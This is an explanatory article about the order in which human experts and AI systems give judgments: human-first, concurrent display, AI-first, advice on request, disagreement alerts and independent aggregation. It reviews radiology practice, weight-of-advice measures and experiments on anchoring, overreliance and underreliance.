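# Ordering human and AI judgment: committing before seeing AI answers

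## The possible orders and what each is meant to achieve

People often judge cases that an AI system also judges. A radiologist and a program may both search a scan for tumours, a judge may read a defendant's file alongside a computed risk score, and a forecaster and a language model may each make an estimate. Someone must decide who answers first and who sees the other's answer. This choice matters because people who have seen an answer tend to drift towards it, whether it is right or wrong. One remedy is to have the person record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but this takes extra effort, and people who have committed to an answer may hold on to a mistake. Designers therefore use several other arrangements too.

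Much of the vocabulary comes from radiology, where programs have marked suspicious spots on images since the late 1990s. A single chest X-ray can show how the arrangements differ.

### One chest X-ray, six ways

Suppose the film shows a small nodule, a rounded spot that could be an early cancer, half hidden behind a rib. The radiologist has to decide whether the patient needs a CT scan. A program has analysed the same film and estimates a 70% chance of a nodule.

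In the *human-first order*, the radiologist first examines the film without the program's output, overlooks the nodule and records a 20% chance that one is present. The output then appears as a box around the spot with the 70% score. The radiologist looks again and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, used this order with veterinary radiologists, who recorded their findings on X-rays of dogs, clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings and could then revise their own. They call it a two-step workflow; other studies call it sequential reading, or AI as a second opinion. It is meant to keep the program from influencing the person's first examination of the case. It also leaves a record of what the radiologist thought unaided, without which it is hard to tell whether the program helped or did harm. However, the radiologist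 has to look at the case twice. Fogliato and colleagues also worry that people find it hard to reverse a decision once they have made it, as research on sunk costs and confirmation bias suggests.

With *concurrent display* (also called one-step or concurrent reading), the box and the score are on the film from the start, so the radiologist has all the information in a single pass and gives one answer. The radiologist will probably notice the nodule behind the rib because there is a box around it. But if the program has boxed a harmless blood vessel, the radiologist starts with a suspicion they might never have had from the image alone, and nobody will know what they would have answered unaided.

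In the *AI-first order*, the radiologist sees the program's answer before examining the film, or examines only the places the program has marked. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a version in which the program picks out candidates and the radiologist makes a diagnosis from them. A radiologist who starts by opening an AI-drafted report is also working AI-first. One tool that writes such drafts, for chest X-rays, is Aidoc's First Read (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This order is meant to save expert time, but it gives the radiologist's own judgment the least protection. If the program misses the nodule behind the rib, a radiologist who checks only the marked places will miss it too. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence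 in thoracic imaging*, wrote that systems of this kind were not yet licensed for clinical work, but feared that young radiologists on call would use other software this way anyway.

*Advice on request* shows the program's answer only when the radiologist presses a button. This avoids interrupting them on films that seem clear, and having to ask may prompt them to think first. Fogliato and colleagues count it among "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to deliberate for longer. But it does little to help catch the nodule behind the rib, because a radiologist who has overlooked it has no particular reason to press the button.

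With *advice shown only on disagreement*, the radiologist reads and reports the film as usual, the program compares its own result with the report, and an alert appears only where the two conflict. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this on 25,104 films from two Dutch hospitals, using software that analysed both the images and the text of the signed reports. The software flagged 5,289 films, and two rounds of human review confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 35 of them. This order saves attention, since about four films in five needed no second look. However, if the radiologist and the program overlook the same nodule, no alert appears, and the radiologist may well take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

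In *independent aggregation*, neither judge sees the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two. This keeps each judgment free of the other's influence right up to the decision. If the radiologist records 20% and the program 70%, for example, the rule might take the average (45%) and order a CT scan for anything above 30%. *A Machine Learning Ensemble Based on Radiomics to Predict BI-RADS Category* cites breast-imaging work in which simple formulas of this sort outperformed both the radiologist and the software. The drawback is that the judges can't discuss the case, so a radiologist who knows that the "nodule" is really the shadow of a nipple has no way to include that explanation in the formula.

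### The errors, in 100 films

Imagine 100 chest X-rays, 20 with a nodule and 80 without, and a radiologist who reads them alone.

| | Radiologist flags | Radiologist clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule present | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No nodule | 8 | 72 | 80 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the reader flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the reader clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. A radiologist who flags more readily will catch some of the four missed nodules but also send more healthy people for scans, so it is hard to interpret either number without the other.

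Suppose this radiologist now uses a program that is sometimes wrong. *Overreliance* means following its advice when the advice is wrong, as when the radiologist would have flagged a nodule but clears the film because the program marked nothing. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when the program boxes one of the four missed nodules and the radiologist dismisses it as a blood vessel. An order that reduces overreliance can easily increase underreliance, because a person who becomes warier of the program also doubts it when it is right. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the AI therefore can't show whether they agreed when it was right or when it was wrong.

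*Anchoring* occurs when a value or answer seen early pulls a later judgment further than its information justifies. A radiologist who moves from an estimate of 20% towards a good program's score of 70% may be learning from the score rather than anchoring on it. Measures such as weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers, do not by themselves separate the two. A radiologist's own first answer can also be an anchor. If the same radiologist would end at 60% after seeing the score first and at 35% after committing first, the order has made a difference, but showing which order serves patients better requires the true diagnoses for many such films.

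*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, pair it with "algorithmic aversion", a tendency to ignore AI output out of mistrust or after a bad experience. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher on medical AI, told Radiology Today that radiologists show both faults, sometimes deferring too much and sometimes discounting valid findings. Rajpurkar calls the second fault "automation neglect".

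### Why it helps to err on different cases

Suppose the program is exactly as good as the radiologist in the table. Its value then depends on which films it gets wrong. If it misses the same four nodules and raises the same eight false alarms, the two never disagree and the second opinion adds nothing. If it misses four different nodules, every nodule is flagged by at least one of them.

Statistically independent errors fall between these extremes. The chance that both judges miss a given nodule is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so flagging a film whenever either judge does gives a sensitivity of 96%. This rule also includes both judges' false alarms, which lowers specificity to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Requiring both judges to flag the film gives a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99%. The judges would differ on about 21 of the 100 films, and a good way of settling those could beat either rule. Disagreement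 shows people which films to recheck, but it can't reveal the ones both judges got wrong.

There is some reason to expect people and programs to err differently. Gleeson and colleagues show three scans: one with a nodule that both the reader and the AI found, one with a nodule that only the reader found, and one with a nodule that only the AI found. Kocak and Cuocolo attribute human errors largely to perception, fatigue and distraction, and AI errors to unfamiliar kinds of case and missing context, so the two sets overlap only partly. But a nodule behind a rib is hard for anyone to find, and Gleeson and colleagues point out that programs trained on radiologists' labels or reports may learn the radiologists' mistakes and missed findings. *Blinded reading*, in which each judge works without seeing the other's answer, stops one judge from copying the other, but it cannot make their errors independent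 if they already had the same blind spots.

Showing a person the AI's answer first can undo any independence between their judgments. Suppose the radiologist and the program with independent errors now work in this order, and the radiologist defers to the program on half of the nodules that it missed and the radiologist would have caught. The chance that both miss a nodule rises from 4% to 12%, yet the record shows two judges in agreement. But the radiologist also finds some nodules only because the program marked them, which is the reason for showing the marks at all. The human-first order is meant to provide both benefits by having the person answer without seeing the AI's answer before the two are exchanged.

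### Second readers and concurrent readers

The labels *second reader* and *concurrent reader* come from computer-aided detection, software that marks possible abnormalities on an image and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a machine that scanned mammograms and highlighted suspicious areas on a monitor. FDA (1998) told the press that the radiologist would first review the mammograms in the conventional way, then switch on the markers, and then look again at the marked areas on the original film.

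This is the human-first order, and FDA meant it to address cancers that radiologists overlook. FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers routine screening detected, another 20 went undetected until later. In about half of those 20, the radiologist had overlooked the signs; the other half looked benign. A marker that appears after the reading helps more with an overlooked spot than with one the radiologist saw and judged harmless. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record accordingly describes the machine's purpose as minimising "observational oversights", and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging called a version of it a second reader, likening it to a second radiologist who checks the first one's films.

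FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance document for manufacturers, describes a different test for each label. For a second reader, the radiologists in the study read each case unaided and see the software's marks immediately afterwards, often in the same session. For a concurrent reader, the marks are available at any time during the reading, so the unaided reading has to happen in a separate session. FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between the sessions so that memory of the images doesn't distort the result. This definition of a concurrent reader seems to cover both marks that are there from the start and marks that the radiologist can call up with a button. The guidance leaves out *triage* software, which has its own regulation and affects which cases people see, in what order, or how many people read them.

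US rules require detection software's labelling to describe the intended reading protocol, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, and a clearance record reproduced by Innolitics describes a 2023 program for dental X-rays as "concurrent read" software. More recently, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the clearance of a detection program built on a foundation model, a large general network adapted to a specific job. A label such as "concurrent read" describes a way of working more than a type of software, since one lung-nodule program listed in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* can be used as either a second or a concurrent reader.

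### Conflicting names

Research papers use these words less consistently than regulators do, so comparing studies by label alone leads to mistakes. It is safer to check in the methods whether the person recorded an answer before the AI's became visible, and whether they could change it afterwards.

The term "independent" causes the most confusion because papers use it differently. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists assessed breast ultrasound images, and the "independent" workflow showed them the image and the AI's assessment together. The word presumably meant that this session was separate from the unaided one, held at least four weeks earlier. In breast screening, some papers call double reading "independent" even though the second radiologist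 knows the first one's opinion, and reserve "blinded" for cases where the second does not. Others use "independent" in its ordinary sense. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes routine double reading as two independent interpretations, followed by a further decision (arbitration) on cases where they differ, and warns that programmes vary in how much the readers share.

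"First reader" has at least three meanings. In the Japanese review of breast ultrasound, it means the AI-first order. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, it means one of two human readers, whom the software might replace. In *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence*, it means that the AI's marks are already on the images when the radiologist begins, which is hard to distinguish from concurrent display. "Concurrent" is also ambiguous. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a UK lung-screening study, a radiographer read each scan before the radiologist, who then accepted, rejected or amended the radiographer's findings.

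"AI-first" and "doctor-first" can also describe a division of labour in which the AI and the doctor do not judge the same thing. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a proposal by Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol in which "AI-first" can mean that software assembles the patient's history and the radiologist alone interprets the image. Some studies give too little detail to classify. Of the nine studies in the aneurysm review that combined AI with human readers, five used the AI as a second reader and two as a first reader, but the reviewers could not tell at what stage the other two used it.

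## Measuring how far an AI answer moves people

Besides the order a study used, a reader needs to know how far the AI's answer moved people and whether they were right to move. Researchers can tell learning from anchoring only if they know what people would have answered alone, how reliable the AI is, and what the true answers were.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure for numerical judgments is *weight of advice*:

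weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist stayed at 40% and 1 if they adopted the AI's 60%. It would be negative if they settled on 35%, because they would have moved away from the AI's estimate.

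The formula does not include the true percentage, so the weight is 0.5 whether the truth is 60%, in which case the AI halved the pathologist's error, or 40%, in which case it moved the pathologist away from the correct answer. A single case therefore can't show whether 0.5 was too much weight.

The benchmark is the weight on the AI's advice that would make the combined answers most accurate over many cases. If neither the person nor the AI leans consistently high or low, and their errors are independent, that weight is P ÷ (P + A), where P is the person's average squared error and A is the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, its squared error is a quarter as large and the weight is 0.8. A pathologist who always moves halfway toward the AI's answer therefore gives the right weight to an equally accurate AI but too little to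 a much more accurate one.

The ratio can also be extreme when the first estimate and the advice are close. A person who goes from 58 to 64 after seeing advice of 60 gets a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers often drop such cases or limit every value to between 0 and 1. Others fit a statistical model that predicts the final answer from the first estimate and the advice. The choice of method can change the result. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the fitted weight was 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, but the ratio, after trimming, was 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert.

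*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that a mean weight may suggest that people blend their own estimate with the AI's when they are using a mixture of strategies. If half of them ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the mean weight is 0.5 even though nobody blended the two estimates.

The formula needs a number, which yes-or-no advice doesn't provide. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decided and rated their confidence again. This design lets researchers count how many people switched to the AI's prediction and measure how far confidence shifted among those who didn't.

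Another way is to ask for probabilities. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs how likely it was that someone was over 21, before and after an AI answered "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people moved towards the AI by 7 percentage points on average. They moved most when it contradicted a confident first answer and hardly at all when it confirmed one, so a small average shift need not mean that people distrusted the AI. Kovach and colleagues also point out that if people don't know how the AI's answers relate to the truth, there is no single correct amount of updating to compare theirs with.

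### Comparing groups when there is no first estimate

Researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice under concurrent display, because the formula requires an estimate made before the person sees the AI's answer. Asking for that estimate first would change the session to the human-first order.

The solution is to assign people at random to different groups and give them the same cases. Suppose that for one image the AI's estimate is 60%, the unaided group averages 40%, the concurrent group averages 54% and the human-first group averages 50% in its final answers. The AI has moved the concurrent group by 14 points and the human-first group by 10. Both groups saw the same image and the same advice before giving a final answer, so the AI's information can't explain the 4-point gap between them.

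People in the human-first order examine the case twice, and some would change their answer on a second look whatever the AI said. Researchers can measure how many by adding a group that looks twice without AI. Group averages can also hide individual changes that cancel out, so researchers should compare the size of people's errors as well as their average answers.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

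Many studies report how often people agreed with the AI. In a hypothetical example, two groups of people see an AI's answers to 100 yes-or-no cases, and 80 of those answers are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the AI is right (80 cases) | 75 | 68 |
| Agrees when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 17 |
| Total agreement | 85 | 85 |
| Correct final answers | 85 | 71 |

Both groups agree with the AI 85 times, but group A gives 14 more correct answers because it is better at spotting which AI answers to reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell when to follow it. It measures both against the payoff a rational person would expect from the same task.

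Even when split this way, agreement does not measure influence, because people often reach the AI's answer without seeing it. The relevant baseline is how often an unaided group gives the same answers.

### What people do with advice from other people

Psychologists studied the sequence of estimate, advice and revision with human advisors long before they studied it with AI. They call the person who decides the *judge*, the source of advice the *advisor*, and the arrangement a judge-advisor system. Their main finding is that people give their own estimate more weight than it deserves. A typical weight of advice in this research is about 0.3.

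Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's answer when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even the highest figure is slightly below the 50% that an adviser as good as the participant would deserve.

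*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible reasons why people stick to their own view. They may anchor on their own first number, or they may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. If writing down a number is the cause, the human-first order makes people more stubborn. If the cause is having an opinion at all, people who see the case and the advice together will be stubborn as well.

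In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group gave a first estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then answered again. The advice reduced this group's average error from 91.2 to 76.2 calories, although its members kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. The other group saw six estimates but not the name of the food, and had an average error of 66.0. Averaging the six estimates would have given an average error of about 55.

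In a second experiment, the researchers stopped asking for a first estimate. People who knew the food still had an average error of 76.0, against 66.1 for those who didn't. Writing down an estimate doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the stubbornness, which slightly reduces the concern about having people answer before they see the AI's answer. However, the comparison is between two separate experiments, and the task suits simple averaging unusually well because it had several equally good advisers.

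The third experiment tested something close to an AI-first order, using people's opinions instead of an AI's. Participants made an estimate from five opinions alone, then learned the name of the food and could revise. Their final error was 66.2, against 78.2 for people who saw the name and the opinions together. But nobody recorded their own estimate before seeing the opinions, so the experiment can't show whether seeing advice first would also have been more accurate than estimating first.

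*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared those two orders directly. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some guessed, then saw advice and could revise, while others saw the advice before the photograph. When the advice was the median of other people's guesses, and so usually sensible, the advice-first group gave fewer answers close to it than the guess-first group. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect, in which people who started from the advice were more critical of it and looked for reasons to adjust.

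Bad advice had the opposite effect. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some participants saw numbers far too high or too low, and those who saw them before guessing stayed too close to them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that people who guessed first were more accurate overall, and that both orders were better than no advice. This is direct evidence for committing first, but the participants believed the advice came from another person, and the task was easy enough that almost anyone could form an opinion.

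Some of this carries over to AI. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, people recruited from South Korean universities rated companies' credit before and after seeing advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. They were more likely to adjust their first estimate when the AI's rating differed greatly from it, but the first estimate remained a strong anchor. They relied on it less when they could also see the company's rating from the previous year.

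### Anchoring to an AI, or trusting it?

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) reports two experiments in an early test of anchoring to AI. The researchers reasoned that people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little because adjusting takes effort, so more time should help them adjust further.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student and the AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training cases that matched this figure. In the 36 test cases, however, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58.3%. On the reversed cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The confidence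 interval for this trend barely excluded zero.

The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that lacked three useful facts the participants could see. The AI was right about 60% of the time, people working alone were right 61.9% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right between 61% and 61.9% of the time. But where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, while people who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right only 37.5% of the time. Telling people that the AI's confidence was low raised this to 43.8%. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that anchoring bias had harmed decisions where the AI was wrong.

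Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that these participants had good reason to follow the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, and the training cases confirmed this. To avoid losing accuracy when the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it in exactly those cases. Following the AI helped them when it was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

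A calculation supports the objection. Suppose a participant reads a student's details and estimates a 30% chance of failing, and the AI then predicts a fail. If the AI is right 85% of the time for passes and fails alike, and its errors are independent of the participant's evidence, its prediction multiplies the odds of failing by 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7. The chance of failing rises to 71%, so a sensible person switches to predicting a fail. At the AI's real accuracy of 58.3%, the multiplier is only 1.4 and the chance rises to 37.5%, so a sensible person still predicts a pass.

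Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring as an exponent above 1 on the AI's evidence. Raising 1.4 to roughly the fifth power gives 5.7, so agreement rates can't distinguish a participant who believes the false accuracy figure and weighs it correctly from one who knows the real accuracy and anchors heavily.

The effect of time doesn't settle the matter either. Participants who have longer to study the facts have better evidence of their own, so they can reasonably defer less. In the second experiment, extra time also did little by itself. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, participants with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those with about 18 seconds.

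Collins is right about these experiments, but people may still anchor to advice. A better test uses a number that carries no information. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same number to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than advice, but those numbers still moved their answers in all four experiments. The age-guessing experiments also suggest anchoring, since people saw the same photograph and the same advice in both orders.

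Collins also argues that the usual problem is that people rely on AI too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. But either following wrong advice or rejecting right advice could produce that result. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports his claim more directly. According to Kovach and colleagues, it found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight.

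### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who used a working AI that made its own mistakes. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with the AI's estimate on the screen. Each round had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

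The experts' average error was smaller in the round with AI. It fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count harmful advice, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgments, or 7%, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold and an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one. In 29 judgments, the AI was right and an expert changed from wrong to right. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones on this measure, even though average error fell. The 7% is a share of all aided judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong.

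In a fitted model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Overturned judgments were no more common with the countdown (19 in each condition), but the experts' average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it.

It is unclear how much of this the AI caused, because no group judged the images a second time without it. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some would have crossed the threshold anyway. A more serious problem is that the fitted weights can make the AI look influential even if the experts ignored it completely. If the experts' two readings and the AI's estimates were all equally scattered around the true percentages, the model would still give the AI a weight of about 0.5, because the AI's estimates would help predict the second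 reading by being close to the truth. Time pressure made the experts' first readings less accurate, which would raise the AI's apparent weight further.

The same difficulty makes it unclear whether the experts could tell good advice from bad. The AI's weight was 0.74 where its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 where it was further away, but a second reading without AI would also tend to land nearer to whichever estimate was closer to the truth. The study is useful evidence that experts' answers can get worse when they are shown wrong advice, but its figures for how far the AI moved them are probably too high. It also can't show whether committing first would have helped, because the AI's estimate was on the screen throughout the second round.

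### What a fair comparison must record

A fair comparison assigns people to the orders at random, gives them the same cases and records:

- each person's answer before the AI's appears in the human-first order, and the answers of a separate unaided group for comparison with the other orders;
- the AI's answer as people saw it, and the true answer from a source that depends on neither judge;
- final accuracy, split by whether the AI was right or wrong;
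- how often people change their answers on a second look without AI;
- what the researchers told people about the AI's accuracy, and how accurate it was on the study's own cases;
- the time people spent on each step.

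## Experiments that change only when the AI answer appears

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three preregistered online experiments comparing concurrent display of AI advice with designs that hold the advice back. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same man. Half of the pairs matched. The advice came from Facenet, a freely available face-recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them how often.

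### Advice on request

In one experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer ("match" or "mismatch") was on the screen from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. On pairs where the AI was right, people did slightly better when its answer was always visible, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. On pairs where it was wrong, they did somewhat better when they had to ask for its answer, but that difference could easily have been chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that people who see less advice follow less bad advice but also miss out on good advice.

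People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it was shown automatically. But they chose which pairs to ask about, and presumably asked when they were unsure, which is when it makes most sense to defer. The difference therefore doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting.

A companion experiment with 77 people supports this reading. The AI's answer was always visible, and people could request a similarity score for the two faces. They did so on 12.6% of pairs, and then followed the AI less than usual. The researchers suggest that people requested an answer when they couldn't decide, and a score when they already doubted the answer. Making the score available on request had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

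### Advice only after a disagreement

The remaining experiment comes closest to the human-first order. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer shown alongside, and 40 by answering first. In the answer-first block, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy. People were correct 93.2% of the time when they answered first and about 92.3% when the AI's answer was shown alongside, but the difference was not significant.

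The two orders produced different errors, however. Scaled up to 1,000 face pairs, the published percentages give these numbers:

| Wrong final answers per 1,000 pairs | Concurrent display | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (925 pairs) | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong (75 pairs) | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

On the 925 pairs that the AI got right, people's first answers were wrong 98 times. The advice led them to correct 58 of these errors, and they kept the other 40. On the 75 pairs that the AI got wrong, people's first answers were right 56 times, and the advice led them to abandon nine of those correct answers. On the other 19, the person and the AI were both wrong, so no advice appeared and nobody reconsidered.

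Answering first therefore reduced errors where the AI was right and increased them where it was wrong, the opposite of what its advocates usually hope for. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. For this experiment, they base that conclusion on the pairs where advice appeared. People had already given the opposite answer on all of those pairs, so they unsurprisingly agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answer on every pair.

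On face pairs where the AI was wrong, the difference in errors between the orders comes mainly from the nine right answers that people gave up. The researchers attribute the extra errors to the 19 shared mistakes, but people would probably have made most of those in any order. With concurrent display, people made 21 errors on such pairs, hardly more than the 19 in the unaided first answers. This is weak evidence about faces in general, because only nine different face pairs in the experiment had wrong advice.

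People also rated their confidence after seeing a contradiction. They were most confident when they rejected wrong advice. When they correctly gave up a mistaken first answer, they felt no more confident than people who were making an error.

In the ordinary human-first order, people always see the AI's answer, even when it agrees with their own. This probably matters little for yes-or-no questions, since agreement gives people no reason to switch, but it could matter more for numerical estimates, because the two answers will almost never be identical.

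### Making people think first

An earlier experiment did find less overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals.

Participants had to choose an ingredient to remove, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or pressed a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less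 than half of the accuracy lost when people saw a wrong suggestion immediately.

Across all meals, the advantage disappeared. People picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. They picked both the right ingredient and the best replacement 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without. Neither difference was significant.

Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs in their main results and found no significant differences among them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of answering first. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort (a trait called need for cognition). People also did best on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff might not adopt those designs voluntarily.

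Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about violence risk. The failure was clearest among participants low in need for cognition.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found a more favourable result in *Thinking Twice*. They gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with obvious but wrong answers, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. One group worked alone and got 33% right. Another could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT from the start and got 48.8% right. A third group could try each puzzle alone before the same questions became available, and nearly everyone did. In this group, 38.5% of first answers and 66.7% of final answers were correct.

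ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always right, so people could misuse them only by ignoring them, and many did. The group with immediate access clicked only 26 times, so at least 15 of its 41 members never saw a ChatGPT answer. The 39 people who tried the puzzles first clicked 52 times. The attempt may have shown them that they needed help, or the separate page offering ChatGPT's help may have made the questions more noticeable. Hussein Keke and colleagues also excluded 17 people whose reports of using ChatGPT didn't match their clicks, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the experiment shows that answering first can reduce underreliance when people would otherwise not consult the AI. It doesn't show what would have happened if the advice had been wrong.

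### Scepticism or better judgment?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the form of the AI's advice. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those cases (20.8% of all trials). The form of the advice affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) similarly finds, across ten datasets, that people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough to make good use of it.

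To reduce overreliance without adding underreliance, a design has to help people recognise which AI answers are wrong. Answering first might do this, since people who have worked through a case can check the AI's answer against their own. But this check is less reliable when their own answer is wrong.

### House prices

Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two orders on London house prices, where an estimate can be partly right, unlike an answer in the face and meal tasks. Participants in the UK saw photographs and details of homes with asking prices between £250,000 and £750,000 and estimated each price. They judged 20 homes alone, then two more blocks of 20 in random order. In one block, they judged each home with an estimate from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the screen. In the other, they made their own estimate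 first and revised it after seeing Gemini's.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| People alone | £125,411 |
| Concurrent display | £84,802 |
| Human-first order, final estimate | £79,004 |
| Gemini alone | £66,250 |

Introzzi had expected concurrent display to do better. The human-first order came out £5,798 ahead, but the difference wasn't significant. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about £2,300 worse to £13,900 better, so a useful advantage for answering first remains possible. The thesis also cites an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022) on classifying noisy images, which found no difference between the two orders.

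Final estimates were on average £39,241 away from Gemini's with concurrent display and £44,342 away in the human-first order, a difference that was not significant either. People who had committed to a figure were evidently willing to change it substantially. In both orders, however, participants would have done better on average by copying Gemini's estimate, so the larger problem was that they gave it too little weight.

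### Summaries before or after the evidence

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of AI summary that Amazon places above customer reviews. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people rated each of four products from its description, then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews and rated it again. They then saw the other source and gave a final rating. The researchers made some summaries and sets of reviews positive and others negative, so the two often conflicted.

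In the fitted model, a summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when shown before the reviews and about 0.4 points when shown after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary.

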